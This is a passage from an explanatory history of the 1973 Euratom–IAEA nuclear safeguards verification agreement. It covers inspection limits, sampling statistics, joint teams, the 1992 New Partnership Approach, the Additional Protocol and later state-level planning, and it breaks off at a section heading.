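Article 2 gives the IAEA "the right and obligation to ensure that safeguards will be applied". In Article 3, Euratom undertakes to cooperate with the IAEA while applying its own safeguards. The IAEA must be able to verify Euratom's findings, and its work must include "independent measurements and observations". It must also take "due account of the effectiveness" of Euratom's system, and Article 4 requires all parties to avoid unnecessary duplication.

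These duties are hard to reconcile. If an IAEA inspector weighs a can of plutonium that a Euratom inspector has already weighed, the second weighing duplicates the first, but it is also the independent measurement that Article 3 requires. The agreement forbids only "unnecessary" duplication, and the two organisations had to work out how much duplication was necessary at each type of plant.

The wording on independent measurements comes from the negotiations over the model agreement in 1970 and 1971. According to Fischer, Japan proposed that the IAEA should verify only that a country was carrying out its controls, without checking the results. The United States and the Soviet Union insisted on measurements, and Japan and the Euratom states conceded. As Fischer understood the Europeans' mandate for their own agreement, they were still to propose that Euratom take responsibility for the safeguards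 the NPT required, while the IAEA made spot checks. The IAEA refused because the treaty gave no basis for this. Under the final text, each organisation applies its own safeguards.

### How the Protocol shares the work

Euratom does most of the paperwork. It collects descriptions of the plants through a questionnaire agreed with the IAEA, receives and checks the operators' reports, and keeps the central accounts. It sends the IAEA a monthly list of the changes in each plant's stock and, after a stocktaking, a full balance.

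The IAEA therefore sees figures that Euratom has already processed. It can ask Euratom to explain any report, and its inspectors can compare the reports with the plant's own records. To hide a change in the figures, Euratom would need the plant to change those records too.

The two organisations examine the design of each plant together, divide it into material balance areas, and choose the strategic points for measurements and instruments. To help protect companies' secrets, Euratom can keep a sensitive drawing on its own premises and let IAEA officials read it there. The two organisations can also draw a balance area around a secret process, so that inspectors measure what enters and leaves without seeing what happens inside.

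Articles 11 to 15 of the Protocol deal with routine inspections. Euratom draws up the general schedule in cooperation with the IAEA. IAEA inspectors attend only some of Euratom's inspections and must only observe whenever this is enough.

An IAEA inspector may also carry out any independent checks that the two organisations have written into the plant's arrangements. He can go further only if he finds it "essential and urgent", if the IAEA could not otherwise achieve the purpose of its inspection, and if nobody could have foreseen the need. For example, if he saw a broken seal on a container that neither inspectorate had planned to measure, he could reasonably insist on measuring it. He would have a weaker case for repeating ten of Euratom's measurements just to be more confident in them.

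The two organisations estimate in advance how many days each will spend at a plant. Article 13 of the Protocol turns these estimates into maximums only if Euratom keeps sending its reports, its information about the plant and its own controls remain valid, and both organisations continue to coordinate their visits. Euratom must also carry out the inspections it has promised. If it planned 200 days of inspection at a plant and sent people for only 80, the IAEA would no longer have to stay within its own estimate.

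A Liaison Committee of Euratom and IAEA representatives meets at least once a year to review these arrangements, and lower-level meetings deal with individual plants. If the IAEA believes that Euratom has not met the conditions, the committee must meet as soon as possible. It can propose a change in the number of inspection days but cannot impose one, because the Protocol gives it no independent chairman and no voting rule for settling a deadlock.

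### One batch of plutonium

Suppose a Belgian reprocessing plant separates 10 kilograms of plutonium and sends it to a West German plant that makes reactor fuel. Euratom and the IAEA have already examined the designs of both plants and written the confidential facility attachment for each.

The Belgian operator records the plutonium in its books as a batch of 10,000 grams, with the date and the areas it is leaving and going to, and reports this to Euratom. Nobody has to notify the IAEA before the shipment, because the plutonium is staying within the seven states. The German company measures the plutonium on arrival and reports 9,990 grams. Euratom compares the two reports, notes the 10-gram difference and includes both changes in its monthly reports to the IAEA.

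Euratom then plans an inspection of the German plant. It tells the IAEA the number, type and expected contents of the items its inspectors intend to check. The IAEA uses this list to decide whether to attend. If it does, it must give Euratom and the West German government at least 24 hours' notice and the names of its inspectors. For a plant that handles only low-enriched uranium, the notice would be a week.

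At the plant, the Euratom inspector picks containers by a random method that both organisations have approved, and one of the containers comes from the Belgian batch. The inspectors may not run equipment or give orders to the staff, so they ask the operator to take a sample. The IAEA inspector watches, checks the calibration of the scales and obtains a duplicate sample for the IAEA to analyse. Euratom later gives the IAEA its working papers. If the IAEA had not sent an inspector, it would have received only Euratom's inspection report.

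The company turns the plutonium into fuel. It ships out fuel containing 9,930 grams and discards another 40 grams in measured waste. For simplicity, suppose this part of the plant held no other plutonium. At the next stocktaking, the staff find 12 grams on the equipment and in the sweepings.

Book inventory: 10,000 − 9,930 − 40 = 30 g

Less the difference found on arrival: 30 − 10 = 20 g

Material unaccounted for: 20 − 12 = 8 g

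Euratom sends the IAEA a balance with these entries. The IAEA checks it against what its inspectors have seen and measured, then reports its own conclusion to Euratom. If the measurement errors come to about 25 grams either way, the missing 8 grams are no cause for concern. Twice a year the IAEA also sends Euratom a statement of what its own books show for each part of the plant.

Inspection is easier once the fuel reaches a reactor. Fischer explained in 1973 that where the operator changes the fuel once a year or less often, one of the inspector's main tasks may be to check the seals on the reactor vessel. Reprocessing and enrichment plants are harder to inspect because the material flows through them as a liquid or gas.

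If the company exported the fuel to Japan instead, Euratom would have to notify the IAEA in advance. IAEA inspectors could measure the fuel and seal it for the journey, but they could not delay the shipment.

### Limits on routine inspection

Article 80 limits the IAEA's routine inspections at each plant by the amount and kind of material there. It uses a unit called the effective kilogram. A kilogram of plutonium counts as one effective kilogram. For uranium enriched to 1 per cent or more, one multiplies the weight in kilograms by the square of the enrichment, written as a fraction:

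1,000 kg of uranium enriched to 4 per cent: 1,000 × 0.04² = 1.6 effective kg

1,000 kg of uranium enriched to 90 per cent: 1,000 × 0.9² = 810 effective kg

Ten tonnes of natural uranium count as only one effective kilogram. The unit gives the most weight to material that is close to being usable in a bomb.

In the formulas below, E is the larger of the plant's stock and its annual throughput, both measured in effective kilograms. An inspector-day is a day on which one inspector has access to the plant for up to eight hours, so two inspectors visiting on the same day use two inspector-days.

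| Type of plant | Inspector-days a year | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor or sealed store | 50 | A power reactor: 50 |
| Other plant with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent | 30 × √E, or 450 if that is more | 400 kg of plutonium: 600 |
| Any other plant | 100 + 0.4 × E | 250 tonnes of uranium enriched to 4 per cent: 260 |

A plutonium plant with 400 effective kilograms has a ceiling of 30 × √400, or 600 inspector-days. The agreement counts 300 days as a man-year, so this equals two inspectors working there all year. The uranium plant in the last row also has 400 effective kilograms, but its ceiling is less than half as high because its material would need further enrichment before anyone could make a bomb from it.

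Plants with no more than five effective kilograms of nuclear material get one routine inspection a year. Five kilograms of plutonium is less than the IAEA's significant quantity of eight, the amount it considers enough for a bomb, so one such plant would not hold enough, though several together might.

Because of the square root, the ceiling rises more slowly than the size of a plutonium plant. A plant with 1,600 kilograms of plutonium instead of 400 would have four times as much material, but its ceiling on inspector-days would only double. This has some statistical justification. If a thief falsifies the same share of the containers in a large store as in a small one, an inspector needs almost the same number of samples to detect it. But a bomb takes the same amount of plutonium wherever it comes from, so a thief at a large plant can falsify a smaller share. Measurement errors also grow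 with the size of the plant. The limits may therefore be least generous at the plants that are hardest to inspect.

These are maximums, and the agreement requires the IAEA to keep routine inspection to the minimum needed to be effective. Fischer writes that Euratom would always spend more inspector-days at a plant than the IAEA.

### A thin sample over a thicker one

In 1973 Fischer explained how the IAEA hoped to do less work under the agreement. Euratom would require the operator to provide samples, and the IAEA would take duplicates of some of them. If the IAEA's results matched the operator's and Euratom's, it would have tested the accuracy of both without repeating all of Euratom's work.

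Fischer called this a "thin" layer of IAEA sampling on top of Euratom's "fatter" one. His conditions were that the IAEA could verify the operator's measurements as well as Euratom's, and that all the samples were purely random.

He gave no figures, but a made-up case shows why the conditions matter. A store holds 1,000 containers of plutonium. The state has emptied 20 of them and filled them with something else, and a proper measurement of any of the 20 would reveal this. Euratom measures 140 containers at random. The chance that it misses all the false ones is a product of twenty fractions, one for each:

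860/1000 × 859/999 × … × 841/981 ≈ 0.05

Euratom therefore has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. If Euratom reports honestly, the IAEA benefits from that result and has little reason to measure another 140 containers itself.

Now suppose that Euratom's inspectors are helping the state and report that all 140 containers are in order. The IAEA picks 35 of the 140 at random and measures them again. A random selection from a random sample is itself random, so the IAEA has in effect sampled 35 of the original 1,000:

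965/1000 × 964/999 × … × 946/981 ≈ 0.49

The IAEA's chance of discovering the fraud is only about 51 per cent. It would have to measure about 77 containers to raise this to 80 per cent, and the full 140 to get back to 95 per cent.

If Euratom also chooses the sample, it can leave out the 20 false containers. The 140 are then all genuine, and so are the 35 that the IAEA measures. The IAEA therefore cannot find anything wrong, even with perfect instruments and honest inspectors.

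Several things make the 51 per cent case less alarming. If the false containers stay in the store and the IAEA draws a new random sample at the next inspection, its chance of catching the fraud by then rises to about 76 per cent. A government might not want to risk even the first inspection. Euratom's inspectors also came from several countries, some of which had good reason to watch West Germany closely. The plant and a number of Euratom officials would all have to keep the deception secret.

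Fischer's method is much better at finding honest mistakes than deliberate deception. If Euratom's detector reads 5 per cent too high on every container, the error will show up across the 35 repeat measurements, and the IAEA might notice it after only a few. The method is therefore a good test of Euratom's technical work but a weaker protection against a dishonest inspectorate, and it fails completely if the IAEA cannot trust how the sample was selected.

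The agreement partly addresses this problem. Under Article 18 of the Protocol, Euratom and the IAEA must agree beforehand on how to select random samples and check the standards for calibrating instruments. Article 75 of the main agreement lets IAEA inspectors watch the sampling, arrange to use their own equipment, and arrange for extra samples if necessary.

Under Article 22 of the Protocol, the IAEA normally takes its samples at the same time as Euratom and from the same batches that Euratom has selected. It may sample separately only if this helps to keep its workload down and the two organisations have agreed to it in advance. It would be sensible to let the IAEA itself draw the random numbers used to choose containers from the full list. The Protocol permits this but does not require it.

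The list must also be complete. Euratom bases its advance statement of what it will inspect on information from the operator, and random sampling cannot find a container that is not on the list.

Unannounced visits are another possible safeguard against a prepared deception. Article 84 allows the IAEA to make some of its routine inspections without notice, but the IAEA must take account of the plant's operating programme and, where practicable, tell Euratom and the government roughly when to expect inspections. The Protocol also requires the two inspectorates to coordinate these visits. It contains no explanation of how the IAEA could do so and still surprise Euratom.

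### When the IAEA is not satisfied

The IAEA can ask for a special inspection if it does not have enough information. After consulting Euratom, it may make extra visits to the places it already inspects, but it needs Euratom's agreement to see other places or information. Mildenstein reports in her article for the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency that member states strongly resisted special inspections and that the IAEA has rarely used them.

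If Euratom refuses access, Article 18 allows the IAEA's Board to call on Euratom or a member state to act without delay when that action is "essential and urgent" for verifying that nobody has diverted material. The Board does not have to wait for any legal dispute to end.

Ordinary disputes about the agreement can go to five arbitrators. Euratom and its member states choose two, the IAEA chooses two, and those four elect a chairman. If either side fails to name its arbitrators, the President of the International Court of Justice can appoint them. The panel's decision is binding and needs at least three votes. Mildenstein notes that nobody has ever brought a case to such a panel under any IAEA safeguards agreement.

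Under Article 19, the Board may find that the IAEA "is not able to verify" that there has been no diversion. Euratom cannot take this finding to arbitration. Before acting on it, the Board must consider how much assurance the inspections have already provided and give Euratom or the state concerned a reasonable opportunity to supply more.

The Board can then report the matter to the IAEA's members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. Under the IAEA's Statute it may also cut off the agency's assistance, ask for the return of materials and equipment, and have the state's membership rights suspended. Losing the IAEA's technical help would have mattered little to a country such as West Germany. A public finding that the IAEA could no longer vouch for its plutonium would have been far more damaging, because West Germany bought enriched uranium abroad and had spent years reassuring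 its neighbours.

The Board "may" do these things but is not obliged to. The agreement gives the IAEA's inspectors a way to bring a problem to the Board, but the Board's members are governments, and they could decide that accusing an important ally was not worth the trouble.

### How independent the IAEA's conclusion is

The first argument for calling the IAEA's conclusion independent is that Article 3 requires the agency to make its own measurements. Article 74 allows it to measure all the material under the agreement. Fischer concludes that this gave the IAEA the right to verify "independently, by means of its own choice" that nobody had diverted material. The IAEA does not need Euratom's approval for its final statement about a plant, and the Board can act on that statement over Euratom's objections.

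Later plans for Britain also suggest that the IAEA's role in inspections did not always stay small. The European Commission's *Draft Council Decision Approving the "Subsidiary Arrangements"* (1979) deals with Britain's separate agreement but was meant to produce the same practical results as the 1973 agreement. For a factory processing 300 kilograms of plutonium a year into fuel, it planned 530 inspector-days for Euratom and 500 for the IAEA. The difference was 20 days for cleaning out the plant, which only Euratom would inspect, and 10 extra Euratom days for stocktaking. The formula in Article 80 sets a ceiling of about 520 days for a plant of this size, so the IAEA planned to use nearly all of its allowance. The document also says that each organisation should have what it needs to draw "its own independent conclusion".

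On the other reading, the IAEA reaches its own conclusion from evidence that Euratom has largely prepared. Euratom processes the accounts, leads the scheduling and takes the first samples. It can object to individual IAEA inspectors, although the Board can intervene if repeated refusals obstruct the work. Mildenstein, who works for the European Commission, reads the Protocol as giving the IAEA a right to be present and observe during routine inspections, while general control stays with Euratom. A later IAEA article describes the result as "joint verification", which is hard to reconcile with the idea of one organisation checking another.

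The IAEA accepted some of these limits for political reasons that had little to do with the quality of Euratom's inspections. Its negotiators maintained at the time that the special arrangements had only technical and organisational grounds. Fischer later called this a "convenient fiction" and admitted the IAEA needed the arrangements to persuade Euratom's members, above all West Germany, to ratify the NPT. He still thought the IAEA had kept its right to verify independently, and the agreement's text supports him.

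The agreement therefore lets the IAEA reach its own conclusions, but partly from evidence that Euratom collects. This is probably enough to expose a company that falsifies its books, or a single government that does so without Euratom's knowledge, because either would also have to deceive Euratom's inspectors, whose work the IAEA can use. The agreement offers less protection if Euratom itself takes part in the deception, which is what worried the Soviet Union. To detect that, the IAEA depends on choosing its own samples and making enough of its own measurements.

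A government outside Euratom could not easily find out whether it was doing so. The facility attachments, which set out the detailed arrangements for each plant, were confidential, and Article 6 forbids the IAEA to pass on what it learns, except for specific information that the Board needs. The Soviet Union could learn from the published agreement that IAEA inspectors had the right to measure plutonium in a West German factory, but not how many containers they would measure.

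## 1973–1992: Two sets of inspectors in the same plants

When the parties signed the verification agreement in April 1973, they had not settled what an IAEA inspector would do at a particular plant. Euratom and the IAEA still had to write the working rules, in documents called "subsidiary arrangements". The two resulting ways of working used far more inspectors than the agreement's drafters had intended, and the two organisations abandoned them in 1992.

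### The documents behind the agreement

The subsidiary arrangements have a general part, which covers matters such as reporting forms and deadlines, and a confidential attachment for each plant. The attachment sets out how often the IAEA makes routine inspections and which strategic points its inspectors can visit. Mildenstein notes in her article for the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency that the IAEA's Board does not usually have to approve these documents, and that they cannot change the agreement. Until a plant had an attachment, the IAEA could make ad hoc inspections to check the first report of the plant's material and any changes since.

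Euratom also had its own rules for each plant, called particular safeguards provisions. Ozga points out that Euratom did not have to negotiate these, so it had much more control over them than over the IAEA's attachments.

Reporting deadlines also affected how many inspectors the IAEA needed. A 1979 European Commission paper contains the draft arrangements for Britain. Their general part closely matched the one for the other countries. Euratom had up to 60 days after the end of each month to report changes in a plant's stock, normally on magnetic tape. If plutonium left a plant on 1 March, the IAEA might not receive the report until the end of May. That was too late to meet its one-month detection goal, so it needed people or instruments in the plant.

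Negotiators began work on the attachments in September 1972. Five years later, the two organisations were still settling how their inspectors would work in the most sensitive plants. In September 1977, seven months after the agreement came into force, the Council of Ministers approved "joint teams" from both inspectorates for these plants. The Commission's paper describes "lengthy and difficult discussions" with the IAEA that ended in "delicate compromises".

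The main dispute was probably over whether IAEA inspectors would take part in the work at these plants or only watch. Under the Protocol, they were to observe whenever that was enough, but in joint teams they did part of the work. Sharing the work disrupted the 1971–1972 rules for calculating how many days each inspectorate would spend at a plant. The two sides had promised to review those rules as they gained experience, but had not done so by 1979. The Commission thought the rules were no longer usable as they stood, but feared that updating them would reopen the whole bargain. It wrote new rules for Britain.

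### Britain and France

As a nuclear-weapon state, Britain had a separate agreement with Euratom and the IAEA. It came into force on 14 August 1978 and implemented the voluntary offer of 1967. Britain drew up a list of civil plants, and the IAEA designated the ones it wanted to inspect. Britain could withdraw material for reasons of national security after informing the IAEA, while West Germany could withdraw it only for non-explosive military use.

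Some of the material in Britain had come with a promise of IAEA safeguards under earlier agreements. The new arrangements suspended those agreements, and the IAEA agreed to designate enough British plants to cover at least the same amount of each type of material. Suppose Britain had imported 100 kilograms of plutonium under such a promise. The IAEA had to safeguard at least 100 kilograms of plutonium somewhere in Britain, but it did not have to be the same plutonium.

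France would let the IAEA check only what France chose to submit. The European Commission's *Annexes to COM(1977)519* (1977) proposed that the negotiators use the British agreement as a model and keep the principle that the IAEA verifies the results of Euratom's inspections. The Commission wanted the same principle in all three agreements so that it could apply its safeguards consistently across the Community.

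NTI, an American non-profit, lists the British agreement as INFCIRC/263 and the French one as INFCIRC/290. Mildenstein explains that Euratom's safeguards in France cover all nuclear material for peaceful purposes, while the IAEA inspects only specific civil installations. The French agreement is now the only one of its kind in Euratom, because Britain left Euratom's safeguards at the end of 2020.

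Britain and France openly made nuclear weapons, so inspections under the two agreements could show only that certain material had stayed in civil use. The agreements also put some British and French companies under the kind of inspection that their West German competitors had to accept.

### Observation and joint teams

At plants that handled only natural, depleted or low-enriched uranium, the IAEA relied on observing Euratom's inspectors. It sent as many inspectors as Euratom did so that it could follow all of their work. If two Euratom inspectors were weighing containers while a third read the accounts, three IAEA inspectors would watch them.

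Joint teams worked in enrichment plants and wherever there was highly enriched uranium or unirradiated plutonium, meaning plutonium that was already separated or in fresh fuel. The Commission wrote rules for Britain that it expected to have the same practical results as those elsewhere. Under these rules, a team had no leader and its members divided the tasks among themselves. Any member could do a job that needed one person, and both inspectorates took part in jobs that needed more. The inspectorates planned the sampling together and made identical copies of all their data, though each could analyse samples for itself.

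The team was supposed to use a single seal on each container. Until the two organisations had a seal that both accepted, each could attach its own. The Euratom inspector normally made the team's requests to the plant's operator, and the IAEA inspector accompanied him or her whenever the IAEA thought it necessary.

These rules allowed one inspector to do a job for both organisations, but the Commission planned almost the same number of inspector-days for each inspectorate at every type of plant. For example, a plant reprocessing fast-reactor fuel, with a throughput of 1,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, would dissolve about 350 batches of spent fuel annually. The plan set aside 350 inspector-days for each inspectorate to check the measurements of what went in. Including other tasks, Euratom would spend 670 inspector-days there and the IAEA 630. Some of this work may have needed two people,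 but the similar totals suggest that the planners expected both inspectorates to be present for most of it.

### The cost in inspector-days

By 1990 the IAEA was spending about 3,000 inspector-days a year in the Euratom states without nuclear weapons. Thorstensen and Chitumbo, two IAEA officials who worked on these inspections, argue in *Safeguards in the European Union* (1995) that much of this was unnecessary. They found that fuel factories took up 60 per cent of the inspection effort under the agreement, and gave figures for three of them. Two made mixed-oxide fuel, which contains plutonium as well as uranium, and took about 650 and 400 IAEA inspector-days a year under joint teams. The third made low-enriched uranium fuel and took 450 under observation. Thorstensen and Chitumbo call these extreme cases, but the three factories together accounted for about half of the 3,000 days.

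The agreement's ceilings on routine inspection did little to prevent this. A factory handling 550 tonnes of uranium enriched to 4 per cent would have had a ceiling of about 450 days.

The Europeans had wanted the IAEA to observe rather than measure so that its presence would be less intrusive. Observation was wasteful because it tied the IAEA's staffing to Euratom's. If Euratom sent three inspectors for its own reasons, the IAEA also sent three, regardless of its own criteria for how much checking the plant needed. Joint teams were meant to solve this problem, but Mildenstein concludes that they also led to systematic duplication and unnecessary cost.

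The laboratories also duplicated work. In 1990 the IAEA took more than 300 samples in the Euratom countries. Thorstensen and Chitumbo assume that Euratom took at least as many, and say that about half of the 600 or more would have been enough. In 1973 Fischer had expected the IAEA to add a smaller amount of sampling to Euratom's, but on these figures the two took about the same number of samples. Whether half would have been enough depends on how far each organisation could trust the other's laboratory. If the IAEA needed its own analysis to reach its own conclusion, some of the extra samples were useful.

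The duplication in research is harder to defend. The two organisations signed a general cooperation programme in 1975. *Main features of the Euratom-IAEA safeguards R and D cooperation programme* describes how they exchanged letters in May 1981 to define areas for joint work, including surveillance, measurement and training. Yet before the 1992 reform they were still developing different video surveillance systems, even though one camera design could have served both.

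### The New Partnership Approach

In September 1991 the senior members of the Liaison Committee, which oversees the agreement, set up a working group to find a better arrangement. The IAEA had just uncovered Iraq's secret weapons programme and had other work for its inspectors. The group recommended abolishing both observation and joint teams. On 28 April 1992 Hans Blix, the IAEA's Director General, and António Cardoso e Cunha, the European commissioner for energy, signed the New Partnership Approach in Brussels.

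Its main principle was "one job, one person". If one inspector could do a task, only one would do it, from either organisation, and both organisations would use the result. They would also share laboratories, choose instruments together, cooperate on research and training, and use equipment in place of inspectors where they could. Each would still decide which checks it needed and reach its own conclusion. The 1973 agreement did not have to change, and the two organisations put the details for each type of plant into papers attached to the subsidiary arrangements.

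Under the plan for ordinary power reactors, for example, each reactor would have one full check of its stock a year and three shorter visits at quarterly intervals, in line with the three-month goal for detecting the loss of plutonium in spent fuel. One inspector from either organisation could make a quarterly visit. The scheme covered 40 reactors, so there would be 120 quarterly visits a year. If the two organisations shared these equally, each would make 60 visits rather than attending all 120.

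When a Euratom inspector goes alone to change the surveillance unit above a spent-fuel pond, the IAEA needs to know that nobody has altered the recording and that the camera was at the right pond. The unit is sealed, and a device on it shows where the inspector installed and removed it. Officials from both organisations then review the recordings together in Luxembourg. In 1995 engineers were still working on a tamper-indicating device for one of the systems.

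At low-enriched uranium factories, the two organisations agreed on one full stock check a year and no more than five routine visits in between. At one mixed-oxide factory, where inspectors were continuously present, they planned to reduce inspections to four or five days a month once the necessary instruments were in place.

Thorstensen and Chitumbo report large reductions in the IAEA's work, measured in inspector-days and not in money:

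| Plants | IAEA inspector-days a year, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First mixed-oxide fuel factory | about 650 | 330 |
| Second mixed-oxide fuel factory | about 410 | 290 |
| Low-enriched uranium fuel factory in West Germany (later Germany) | 450 | 65 |
| All plants under the 1973 agreement | about 3,000 | about 1,200 |

The New Partnership Approach explains only part of the fall of 1,800 days. Two large plants had shut down, and the first mixed-oxide factory was not fully operating. Inspectors at that factory had also dropped a laborious scheme for tracking individual mixes of material through it. The three factories in the table account for 825 of the days saved, and the closures must explain part of the rest. The best evidence for the reform is the uranium factory, where the IAEA cut its effort by about 85 per cent, mainly by making only the visits that its own criteria required and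 sending one inspector to the interim visits.

The change took several years. In November 1993 the British government told Parliament that it supported the approach and hoped the continuing negotiations would succeed (Hansard, 1993). The IAEA expected to extend the approach to the remaining types of plant in 1995. It used some of the time it saved for inspections in the new states of the former Soviet Union.

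### Could the IAEA still reach its own conclusion?

If a Euratom inspector measures a container alone and the IAEA uses the figure, the IAEA is relying on the organisation it is supposed to verify. Blix knew this would worry member governments. In June 1992 he told the Board that they would probably accept a genuine partnership, but that arrangements "tantamount to a delegation" of the IAEA's tasks would be unacceptable. The IAEA had to keep access to all the information it needed and be able to meet its own safeguards goals.

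The IAEA answered that "quality control measures" would accompany the shared work. Thorstensen and Chitumbo say these measures allowed each organisation to draw an independent conclusion, but do not explain how many of Euratom's measurements the IAEA would repeat or how it would choose them. Those details matter because a few repeated measurements, like Fischer's thin layer of samples, are better at exposing a faulty instrument than a deliberate fraud.

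The safeguard is stronger at reactors, where the IAEA can examine the recording itself instead of accepting a Euratom inspector's word for what happened at the pond. To deceive it, someone would have to defeat the seal or the location device, or move fuel without the camera recording it. At a fuel factory, where material changes form and inspectors depend on measurements, the IAEA has to trust more of what Euratom tells it.

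The old arrangements had not given the IAEA complete independence either. An observer could watch Euratom weigh a container without knowing whether someone had tampered with the scales, and sending a second observer would not have helped much. Many of the days that the IAEA saved would therefore probably have done little to catch a dishonest inspectorate. The samples provided a better check, because the IAEA could analyse them separately in its own laboratory and compare its results with Euratom's.

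Euratom also had reason to worry about its own role, because "one job, one person" could mean that an IAEA inspector worked alone. Mildenstein warns that applying the principle without Euratom is legally complex, because the 1973 agreement is based on cooperation between the two inspectorates.

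## 1991–2026: Undeclared activities, new IAEA powers and Euratom today

In 1992, Euratom and the IAEA adopted the New Partnership Approach, which made it cheaper to check the material that governments had declared. By then, Iraq had given them reason to worry about material that governments kept secret. The IAEA responded by acquiring powers that went beyond Euratom's, and it had to deal directly with national governments to use them.

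### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq was a party to the NPT and had a safeguards agreement of the same general type as Euratom's. IAEA inspectors regularly visited its declared research reactors and accounted for the fuel. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers discovered that Iraq had also been trying to enrich uranium for a bomb, partly in other buildings on the same site. The earlier inspectors had been right about the declared fuel, but their routine visits did not include those buildings.

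Material accountancy cannot find a plant like this, because the accounts still balance if a government never records some of its uranium. Philip Farley of the US State Department had made this objection to Article III of the NPT in 1967.

Euratom had the same weakness. In her article for the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, Mildenstein explains that Euratom's inspections mainly look for errors in operators' accounts, differences between a plant and its declared design, and diversion. Euratom does not routinely test the environment for traces of undeclared work, and sending more inspectors to the declared plants would not have fixed this weakness.

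### The Additional Protocol

In 1997 the IAEA's Board approved a model Additional Protocol, which a country accepts in addition to its safeguards agreement. The protocol gives the IAEA more information about a country's nuclear industry and access to more places, so that the agency can look for undeclared activities. The protocol for Euratom's non-nuclear-weapon states came into force on 30 April 2004, after all of them had ratified it. France's separate protocol took effect on the same day, according to the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974 on the application of Euratom safeguards* (2025).

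The protocol for the non-nuclear-weapon states divides the new declarations as follows:

- National governments declare nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, factories that make certain equipment, trade in such equipment, and their nuclear plans for the next ten years.
- Euratom declares uranium mines, material not yet pure enough to make into fuel or enrich, and material that the IAEA has exempted from safeguards.
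- Governments and Euratom share responsibility for describing every building on a nuclear site and for reporting where certain radioactive waste is.

Governments received the first group because the Euratom treaty deals with nuclear material and the installations that handle it. A factory that makes rotors for gas centrifuges may contain no uranium, so it does not appear in Euratom's accounts. But a country planning a secret enrichment plant would need the rotors, so the IAEA wants to know who makes them.

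Mildenstein describes Euratom's role under the protocol as that of "a mere information broker". Some governments have asked the Commission to do part of their reporting, but she thinks this does not change Euratom's subordinate position. Member state representatives also joined the Liaison Committee, where only Euratom and the IAEA had met before.

Euratom arguably has the power to look for undeclared material itself, since its treaty requires it to make certain that nobody diverts nuclear material and gives its inspectors access to "all places". Mildenstein finds this argument strong, but thinks it equally plausible that the treaty does not grant this power, because its drafters did not design it as a non-proliferation treaty.

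The protocol also gives IAEA inspectors "complementary access", the right to visit any place on a nuclear site, including buildings where the operator has declared no nuclear material, as well as closed plants and other declared locations. In some cases they can give less than two hours' notice. They can also take environmental samples, for example by wiping a surface with a cloth and analysing the dust. If the dust in a supposed warehouse contained particles of highly enriched uranium, the government would have to explain how they got there. A secret plant far from any declared site would still be hard to find, but the IAEA is better able to follow up a clue.

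### Fewer visits and less warning

If the IAEA finds no sign of diversion or of undeclared activities in a country, it can apply "integrated safeguards" there. These combine its old and new powers in the most efficient way, usually with fewer routine inspections. For example, if the IAEA has good reason to believe that a country has no secret reprocessing plant, it can check spent reactor fuel less often.

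A Euratom inspector told Mildenstein that integrated safeguards had reduced the number of quarterly visits but made planning harder, because the IAEA now carries out random inspections at short notice. The advantage of these is that nobody at the plant can prepare for a known date. Suppose the IAEA stops making quarterly visits to forty reactors and instead picks ten of them at random each year. Someone who removes fuel from one reactor has a 25 per cent chance of receiving a random visit that year. If a government removes fuel from four, the chance that inspectors visit none of them is:

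30/40 × 29/39 × 28/38 × 27/37 ≈ 0.30

It therefore has about a 70 per cent chance of at least one visit. The quarterly inspectors were certain to come, but the government would have known roughly when. Random visits make sense only alongside cameras, seals and regular stock checks, because someone who takes material from a single reactor has a 75 per cent chance of not meeting a random inspector.

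The IAEA announces its short-notice inspections only 24 to 48 hours ahead. Euratom has to take part in some of them, so it keeps inspectors on stand-by. Euratom made 82 unannounced or short-notice inspections in 2020 and 62 in 2021, some of them with the IAEA and at its request. Most of Euratom's inspections are still planned ones.

IAEA inspectors have also made some unannounced inspections alone, without telling the Commission in advance. The 1973 agreement had left unclear how the IAEA could surprise a plant while coordinating with Euratom. These inspections offer some protection against the Soviet Union's greatest worry, that Euratom's own officials might help to hide something.

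### One Community or twenty-six countries

The verification agreement now covers 26 non-nuclear-weapon states, up from seven in 1973. The IAEA increasingly plans its inspections of each state separately. Under what it calls the "state-level concept", it considers a country's nuclear activities as a whole and writes an internal plan for verifying them. It first did this mainly for countries under integrated safeguards, and later for countries with only an ordinary safeguards agreement.

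For example, suppose two countries have identical reactors, but only one has a laboratory that can separate plutonium. The IAEA might decide to check spent fuel more often in the country with the laboratory. This is a sensible use of inspectors if each country manages its own nuclear industry. But the 1973 agreement does not require Euratom to notify the IAEA in advance when material moves between the countries it covers. Fuel from the country without a laboratory could therefore end up in the other, and an assessment of the first country alone would underestimate what could happen to its fuel. The Additional Protocol partly addresses this by requiring Euratom to inform the IAEA of certain transfers between its members.

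The legal difficulty is that the member states have handed their safeguards powers to the Community. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2023)793* (2023) describes the supervision of nuclear material as Euratom's "exclusive competence". Mildenstein reads a 1978 ruling of the European Court of Justice to mean that safeguards are no longer a matter of national sovereignty. If the Spanish government agreed directly with the IAEA on a new way to inspect Spanish fuel factories, it might be exceeding its authority.

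The IAEA also has a good case, because each country made its own promise under the NPT and Euratom is not a party to the treaty. The IAEA can hardly judge whether Spain has kept its promise without considering Spain as a whole, including activities outside Euratom's powers. The state-level plans are internal documents, and Mildenstein reports that they contain only measures existing agreements allow. On this view, the IAEA is deciding how to use its existing rights and does not need new permission from Euratom.

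Some IAEA officials have nevertheless expected the relationship to change. K. Murakami and three colleagues in the agency's safeguards department wrote a paper on moving beyond the New Partnership Approach. Mildenstein cites it in discussing whether the approach can continue and which of its arrangements the two organisations will have to reconsider.

She concludes that the two methods are compatible. The New Partnership Approach governs work on declared material at the plants, where the IAEA can hardly apply the 1973 agreement properly without Euratom. The state-level concept deals with the country as a whole, which she considers outside the Community's powers. She wants the Commission to make sure that any difference in treatment between countries has a non-discriminatory reason.

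Mildenstein works for the Commission, which has an interest in keeping Euratom involved. Her claim that inspections under the 1973 agreement depend on Euratom's participation therefore calls for caution, although the agreement's text largely supports it. Her concession that Euratom has no power over the country as a whole is more persuasive because it goes against her employer's interest.

The most natural reading of the agreements is that the IAEA may assess each country separately but cannot use the result to change the inspection arrangements without Euratom. The detailed attachment for each plant is a legal document that both the IAEA and Euratom have accepted, and an internal IAEA plan cannot override it. Disagreement is still possible when an attachment allows a range of inspections and the IAEA chooses within that range for reasons it has not discussed with Euratom. No court or arbitration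 panel has settled the question.

### Nine sanctions in thirty years

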